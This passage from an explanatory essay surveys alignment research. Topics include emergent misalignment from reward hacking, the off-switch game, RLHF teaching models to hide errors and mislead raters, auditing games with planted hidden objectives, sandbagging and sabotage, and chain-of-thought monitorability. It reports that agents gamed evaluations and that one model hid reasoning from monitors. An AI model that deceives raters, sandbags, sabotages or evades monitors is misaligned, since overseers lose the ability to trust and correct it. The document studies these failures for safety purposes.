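In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what happens when a model learns to cheat in training. The researchers gave a pre-trained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments where those cheats worked, taken from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers'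 aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage AI safety research.

Ordinary safety training, which used human feedback on chat-like questions, made the model behave well in similar conversations but left it misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating in the first place. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped. The model kept cheating but largely did not develop the other misbehaviour.

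This last remedy resembles the computer security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, an explanation that made the behaviour legitimate stopped it from spreading. A model seems to learn both to do what scored well and something about what kind of agent would do it, and what it learns about the agent depends on the surrounding text. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments where cheating was possible, so the experiment shows what can happen in training but not how often it does.

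### Different goals at similar levels of capability

The most direct test of orthogonality in real systems would hold capability fixed and vary the training. Mazeika and colleagues came close to this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They had a larger model simulate American citizens, using profiles based on census data, and vote on pairs of outcomes, then fine-tuned the small model to match the votes. Its agreement with the majority on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open-ended questions, it named its highest-ranked option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before the training. The training changed what the model ranked highly but mostly preserved how much its rankings guided its answers.

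Graham and colleagues' economics models are another example. Both started from GPT-4.1, but one learned to give left-leaning answers to technical questions and the other learned to give right-leaning ones. Neither experiment gave a model a goal as strange as wanting paperclips, and a political slant is far from being a final goal. Still, within this modest range, models with the same underlying abilities used them for different ends.

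Commercial models also differ in how they behave under pressure. *AM-Bench* (2026) placed ten frontier models in 35 scenarios that tested whether they would misbehave as agents. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro faced a threat and had an opportunity to act, it misbehaved in 62.1% of cases on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. No two models were vulnerable in the same way. The comparison doesn't match the models for capability, and a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models are all converging on one set of motives, even if they agree about matters such as poverty and asteroids.

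These varying goals do not look randomly drawn from all possible goals. If training picked goals at random, there would be no reason to expect models from different companies to rank 500 outcomes similarly, or a justification in the training text to prevent cheating from spreading. The CoinRun agent's mistake was not random either. Its skill at avoiding obstacles was not enough alone to predict where it would run, but someone who had looked at the training levels could have narrowed it down to two places.

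## Human feedback in training, in theory and experiment

A person who saw the CoinRun agent run past the coin could have marked that run as worse than one that reached it. This is the basic reason for using human feedback in training. If intelligence doesn't supply the right goal, information about the goal has to come from somewhere else, and people know at least roughly what they want.

Designers can sometimes write this information down in advance, as they do when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, but for many tasks they can't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function often rewards behaviour that nobody wants. Most people couldn't write a better function, but they can recognise when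 the robot has scrambled the egg.

Feedback can still fail if the system doesn't treat a person's judgement as evidence about the goal, or if that judgement is wrong too often to be useful.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how these two conditions interact. A robot considering some act has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the act or switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for her but isn't sure what that is.

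Suppose it believes that the act is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The value of 6 depends on her knowing what the act is worth and stopping it if it is bad. Waiting is best because her decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. Earlier work had tried to make agents accept shutdown by adjusting their utility functions, but according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

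People make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e.

This is positive as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, the robot would do better to switch itself off than to ask her.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own version, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an act worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and β measures how unreliable she is. With β = 10, she would wrongly stop the good act 27% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 3.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this formula as unrealistic in most cases, along with the original assumption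 that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, and works out what the robot should do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

Now suppose that the robot is certain the act is worth +10. Acting yields 10 and waiting yields 10 × (1 − e), so the robot gains nothing by waiting and loses if there is any chance that she will err. Sometimes the robot should act without waiting. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer him an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong would also act without waiting. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use. The loss in usefulness also grows when the robot has more acts to choose from.

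The main limit of the game is its assumption that the robot already cares about the person's interests, which we can't take for granted under the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip maximiser would learn nothing from her decision about how many paperclips an act would produce. She might also switch it off before it had finished, so it would do best to act without waiting for her. The game therefore explains how a well-meaning machine could remain corrigible, but not how to build one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-meaning robot might disable the switch if it had other ways to learn what she wants, then find out and decide for itself.

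### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues' method tries to give a system the right goal in the first place. It has four steps, which run continuously:

1. The agent acts, and a program selects pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches a pair and says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict her choices.
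4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to score highly with the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If r(A) is the total for clip A, the predicted probability that she prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which resembles the way chess ratings predict who will win. If A's total is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that she will choose A 73% of the time, and if it is 3 higher, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit her actual choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one choice in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

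"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the Atari results were more mixed. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The raters saw less than 1% of what the agent did. In under an hour, 900 comparisons taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward.

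Agents sometimes learned better from human raters than from the true score. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it rarely gets any reward to learn from. The raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to improve on. They gave it hints about how to reach the goal as well as information about what the goal was.

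In the puzzle game Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley went on forever. A program with access to the true score had made these comparisons, so they contained no human errors. But they covered only a beginner's play, and the reward model had to extrapolate to everything the agent learned to do later. People therefore have to keep giving feedback as the agent's behavior changes.

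Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the same cycle for language models, with written answers in place of video clips.

### Learning with vetoes

An agent that learns from comparisons has to do something bad before anyone can rate that behavior poorly. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents without a single catastrophic mistake. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down video game, blocked any catastrophic move before it took effect and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, which had learned to imitate the person's decisions, took over for the rest of training.

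Video games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose which events would count as catastrophes. The Pong agent wasn't allowed to enter a zone at the bottom of the screen, and the Space Invaders agent wasn't allowed to shoot its own barriers. Both learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, whereas agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant dying on the first level, the method cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them.

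In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment, which let it replay part of the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to prevent this because the scene looked unlike its training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their labels, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

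The agents that played safely hadn't necessarily learned the right goal. Long after the Pong agent had mastered the game, its probability of trying a forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the agent never stopped causing them, because it kept forgetting how bad they were and had to relearn it. A veto can make behaviour safe without changing the goal behind it, so safety depends on the Blocker working for as long as the agent runs. In Pong, the Blocker was reliable enough to stop even an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

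Vetoes also take far more human time in harder environments. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations she has to watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would try to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. Teaching the Blocker by watching that agent would take 110 days. The better an agent behaves, the longer a supervisor has to wait to see what it does wrong. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching.

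Robotics researchers have since found ways for robots to learn more from each human intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method that gives the robot a negative reward when a person steps in, so it can learn from the intervention even if the person's correction is clumsy. In most of these systems, the person still has to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and show it what to do instead. *UniIntervene++* gives those jobs to a second learning agent and keeps the person as a backup.

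### Raters who see only part of what happened

Someone supervising an AI that plays Pong can see the whole screen, but someone rating a language model that searches the web or runs commands on a computer may see only its final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training does in such cases. In one of its examples, an assistant installs software for a user and can hide error messages from her by redirecting them.

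Suppose a working installation is worth 10 to her and a broken one −5. When she sees a short log with no errors, she is 90% confident that the installation worked, so she scores it 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5. The assistant can also print a long log that proves the installation worked, but reading it takes time she values at 1.

| What the assistant does | True value | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows the error | −5 | −5 |
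| Fails and hides the error | −5 | 8.5 |
| Succeeds with a short log | 10 | 8.5 |
| Succeeds with a long log | 9 | 9 |

Training on her scores teaches the assistant to hide its failures and to waste her time when it succeeds. Lang and colleagues call these faults deceptive inflation and overjustification. They prove, under certain assumptions, that if RLHF on partial observations produces a policy that isn't truly the best, the policy will show at least one of them. The proof doesn't require the system to intend to deceive, only to do whatever scores well.

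The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it. In the example, she would know how often the assistant has failed when the log is clean and would score clean logs accordingly, though with that much knowledge she would hardly need to look at the log.

A more realistic remedy is to work out what raters believe when they see a given log, and correct their scores accordingly. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers what a rater values from her feedback. In other cases, different values would lead to the same feedback, so collecting more of it wouldn't help. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the approach to raters who can see everything but can't take it all in. But developers have to know what the rater believes, which may be no easier to find out than what she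 wants.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same idea to evaluators who see only part of an agent's run and defines their error as their average score minus the true value. For the hidden failure in the table, that error is 8.5 − (−5) = 13.5.

### Raters who run out of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

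The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes for each question, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Each rater judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests. The results of those tests agreed with human judgements almost as well as two humans agreed with each other.

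| Task | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, raters approved more of the outputs in every case, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss. In the off-switch game example, asking a person stopped being worthwhile at an error rate of about 43%, and both the programmers and the readers ended up above that. The stakes in that example were invented, but it shows that the value of deferring to a person doesn't depend only on the person, since training the system can reduce it.

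Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the raters weren't being lazy. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

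Armstrong's committee of overseers could hold a superintelligence to a goal only if the superintelligence couldn't trick them. Wen and colleagues' models had about seven billion weights, small by current standards, but they still became better at getting wrong answers past people who were trying to catch the errors.

### How far that result holds

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the reading task. The software cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models had no access to the passage at all, so they couldn't assess whether an answer was correct. Under these conditions the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna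 and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement.

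The problem was milder in the programming task, where the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain that model or repeat any of the tests with human raters. According to them, the original team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators don't see everything either.

The criticism seems right about the reading task, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. The criticism also fits Lang and colleagues' theory well, because a reward model without access to the passage is an extreme case of a rater who sees only part of what happened. Once the reward model had access to the passage, giving the right answer became a good way to score.

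Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. Users who click a thumbs-up are usually less careful than people hired to check answers. The best-known case may be from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users so much that it had become unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) discusses this case alongside earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in one of Anthropic's datasets were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. These raters may have understood the answers and just liked being agreed with, in which case more information wouldn't have helped.

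*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with other kinds of misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

### Helping the rater

If raters fail because they can't check the work, another AI system might help them check it. In debate, two models argue for different answers, ideally pointing out each other's mistakes, and a judge decides between them. With AI critique, a model lists the problems it finds in an answer before the rater scores it. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight because they are meant to keep working when systems become too capable for people to judge unaided.

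In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Their judges hadn't read the whole story, and Wen's team gave this as the reason for hiding the passage from their reward models. But Chandna and colleagues point out that Khan's judges had several other ways to check an argument. Without those aids, a judge could only go by how convincing the argument sounded. The contrast is some evidence that the aids matter, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much.

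Debate and critique also need to be tested on subtle, misleading errors. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on assisting raters hadn't done this. A critic that finds ordinary bugs may miss those in code from a model whose training has shaped it to write programs that pass inspection. If the critic is also trained on human approval, it is rewarded for being convincing, just like the model it criticises.

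Another approach is to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. People can't yet practise on systems that are smarter than they are, so researchers use the weaker model as a stand-in for people. It labels examples, often wrongly, and the stronger model learns from the labels. The standard measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

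where the ceiling is the stronger model's score when it learns from correct labels. Suppose that the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that recovers 23% of the gap scores 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% scores 79.4%.

*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) describes a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which human researchers spent seven days looking for better ways to train a strong model with a weak supervisor and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of $18,000, and recovered 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work as a way to help safety research keep pace with increasingly capable models.

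The agents could make such rapid progress because they had a score to improve. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could calculate how much of the gap each method recovered. Nobody will have an answer key for questions beyond every human expert, so a method that works in this test might fail on those questions without anyone noticing. The Intelligibberish blog post *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026) says that the agents also tried to game the evaluation in four ways. If so, people had to check the agents' research for the same fault it was meant to prevent.

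### Automated alignment researchers

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains language models to fix safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with minimal human intervention. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger test, in which Claude agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and used the results to improve their next attempt. They had to raise scores on several public safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

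According to Anthropic, the agents found fixes for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the researchers had held back, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with a user trying to make the model misbehave. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

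This is strong evidence that AI systems can do much of the work of correcting a model once someone has defined what counts as a failure, but people still have to supply that definition. To build a benchmark for sycophancy, they have to distinguish flattery from justified agreement, and for political bias they have to decide what a neutral answer would be. Someone also has to decide how much ability a model may lose in exchange for better behaviour, and greater skill at training models doesn't settle any of these questions.

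People also have to judge whether a better score means a better model. Held-back benchmarks make it less likely that the agents found a trick that suits only one test. But the programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed tests that the raters had only just written, and many were still wrong, because the raters tended to write the same simple kinds of test that training had rewarded passing. Several benchmarks for deception could similarly miss the same kinds of deception if their designers had the same idea of what deception looks like. To find them, someone would have to look for deception in situations that none of the benchmarks cover.

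Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks could already measure them. An automated researcher can't raise its score on a failure that nobody measures, and it may make that failure worse without anyone noticing. The remaining human work is therefore much smaller than rating thousands of answers, but each decision matters more. A rater who misjudges one answer adds a little noise to the training data, whereas a mistake in a benchmark affects every model that an automated researcher trains to do well on it.

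## Why opacity hides goals, and what tests of interpretability have found

Quite different goals can produce the same behaviour, and the cases where those goals would lead to different behaviour may be the ones supervisors see least. Testing therefore can't always make up for not understanding how a model works, which is a large part of why opacity matters.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

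In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer from an agent's behavior what reward it is pursuing. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions that would make a given way of behaving optimal. The set always contains more than one function. It always includes the function that gives every action a reward of zero, because every way of behaving then earns the same total.

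Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether two rewards are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20. Observing behavior in more varied situations can remove some of the rest. A cat that always sleeps by the stove may like the warmth or the spot, and moving the stove will show which.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that another ambiguity remains if the agent might make mistakes. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns its wants into actions, including its biases and blunders. The pair fits the agent's behaviour π if

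p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Three absurd explanations are always available:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- It wants to perform exactly the actions it performs, and it is perfectly rational.
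- It wants to avoid exactly those actions, and it always chooses the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd explanations, because they are among the simplest. Each adds little to a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of someone's wants and weaknesses is complicated. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the agent has the opposite goal and pursues it in the opposite way. An observer therefore needs some assumptions that don't come from observation. People seem to share many such assumptions about each other, since they often agree about who is being irrational. It is less clear that the same assumptions hold for a neural network.

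This result is less of a problem for supervisors than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. A supervisor who knew this could predict the agent perfectly and would hardly need to know its goal. Real supervisors have seen only a sample of an agent's behavior, and they need some idea of its goal to predict the rest.

### What a hundred clean audits show

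Suppose that one office assistant wants to get its tasks done and another wants its supervisor's approval. When she sees everything, the way to win her approval is to do the task well, so the two assistants act alike. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | wants approval) / P(behaviour | wants task done).

If both assistants would certainly have behaved as she observed, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, even after a million such cases.

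Now suppose that 2% of all cases would separate them. Perhaps she normally reads only the final report, and in those cases an assistant could please her by hiding a failure. She picks 100 past cases at random and investigates each one thoroughly. The probability that none of them is a separating case is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13.

If she began with even odds, 100 clean audits would lower the probability that she has the approval-seeker to about 12%. She would need 149 audits to bring the chance of missing every case that separates the two below 5%. If only one case in 10,000 separates them, she would need about 30,000 audits.

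Random audits are an inefficient way to find out which goal an assistant has. A supervisor who already suspects approval-seeking can set up a case where an honest report would displease her, and one such case might be enough to detect it. But she has to think of the rival goal first, just as someone had to notice that the coin in CoinRun was always next to the wall. The calculation also assumes that the assistant can't tell in advance which cases she will investigate. If it can, it will act in those cases as it would if she saw everything.

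### Reading a model's internal activity

Looking inside the two assistants could help because they may compute different things even when they act alike. Only the approval-seeker has to work out what its supervisor will see. If an investigator could detect that calculation, she might learn something even from the 98% of cases in which the assistants behave the same way.

The raw material is easy to get for anyone who has the model. As a network processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, and a computer can record all of them. The hard part is finding out what they mean. Researchers have several ways to try:

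- A linear probe is a simple formula trained on labelled examples. Given activations h from honest and deceptive answers, training finds weights a and a constant b such that a·h + b tends to be positive for the deceptive ones.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.
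- Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This helps show whether a pattern influences the behaviour or merely accompanies it.

White-box methods use a model's activations, while black-box methods use only what the model writes. To be much use, either kind has to work on a model whose goal the investigator doesn't know, so researchers test them in auditing games. One group trains a flaw into a model, and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

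### Audits of models with planted flaws

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to believe that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate or advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to satisfy those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams, each with black-box or white-box access to the model, then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded.

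Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same model to AI investigators, which can start afresh any number of times. A single investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were key to success, but an outside supervisor might have neither. Bricken and colleagues caution that their investigator might do worse on other games because they developed it on this one.

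Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested more models and more tools. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another flatters everyone. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 studied each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

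| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

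Some tools provided good evidence that the investigator failed to use. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write the expected test answers directly into its programs when it couldn't solve a problem. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never linked the features to the behaviour. Steering towards honesty did harm for a different reason, since it often made models admit to faults they didn't have. A better investigator would probably get more out of the same tools, so the results in the table depend as much on Claude Haiku 4.5 as on the interpretability tools.

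Most of these flaws are also habits rather than goals. A model that flatters everyone does so in almost every conversation, so an investigator can find the flaw without any theory of the model's goals. The behaviours that appear only with certain people or topics are closer to the case of the two office assistants.

Sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, is even harder to detect. A wrong answer looks much the same whether the model couldn't find the right one or withheld it. This is the ambiguity between a bad planner and an unexpected goal, and it matters to anyone who uses test scores to decide which models are dangerous. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models and another spend 160 hours trying to identify the sandbagging ones. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They missed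 a sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

Linear probes for deception did better than reading the models' answers, but they gave false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them. False alarms would matter even more outside a game. Suppose one model in 100 is sandbagging, and a probe flags 90% of sandbaggers and 10% of harmless models. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 sandbaggers and 990 harmless models, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be sandbagging.

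Taylor and colleagues had more success at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training a model on one correct answer to a question like those in the test restored the full performance of every sandbagger. Because this sometimes improved harmless models too, it couldn't reliably identify the sandbaggers, but that may not matter to someone who only wants to know how capable a model is. The method requires a correct answer to train on. It also worked on models that other researchers had trained to underperform, and these may respond more easily than a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

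Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor who had two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly, while the agent's own reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs.

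The agent failed even though it had found the evidence. It had almost always flagged individual conversations that contained sabotage, but they disappeared among thousands of others in the overall summaries and averages. Averages are a poor way to look for a flaw that appears in one case out of fifty. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

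In all these studies, the experimenters planted the flaw in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to do this may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually throughout training would. On the other hand, the experimenters designed the hardest models to defeat the auditors, which isn't an aim of ordinary training.

### Words the model hasn't written

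In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a new white-box tool called the Jacobian lens. It translates activations into words that the model is disposed to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how much a small change in that layer's activations changes the final layer's activations, and average the result over a thousand texts:

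J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ gives a rough estimate of their effect on the final layer, and the model's usual output step converts that estimate into a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts picks out what the activations generally dispose the model to produce, rather than what it happens to produce next in one conversation.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the model from Marks and colleagues' game. Even for questions unrelated to its hidden objective, such as "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" often appeared among the top 25 at the start of its answer. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the objective. Observers couldn't get this kind of evidence from behaviour alone, because a correct answer to 17 times 23 fits almost any goal.

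They also tried the lens on the model that had learned to cheat in Anthropic's study of reward hacking. On ordinary requests for code that gave the model no opportunity to cheat, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". The same words had already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. The signal may therefore partly reflect what the model learned about itself from the documents rather than a settled intention.

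In both tests, the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot". The lens is also limited to single words. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic thinking passes through the part of the model the lens reads, and well-practised misbehaviour might not. *J-Space*, an explanation of the method on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduced a small example on an open model. Blind audits by people outside Anthropic would better test whether the lens can find goals the auditor hasn't been told about.

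### The chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is easier to read than its activations because it is in words. It can be informative because a model can do only limited computation before producing each word. On a long problem, the model does better if it writes down intermediate steps and uses them later, and a person or another model can read those steps.

But a model's chain of thought may leave out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought usually didn't mention the hint. For a supervisor, an innocent chain of thought is therefore much weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

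In the same year, Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued that developers should try to keep the chain of thought readable. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, the paper called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, and its co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a decline in one of its own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It is also better at controlling what the chain of thought contains. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, quotes figures from OpenAI's tests of this control for reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the short pieces of text that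 models process:

| Model | Chains of thought it successfully controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

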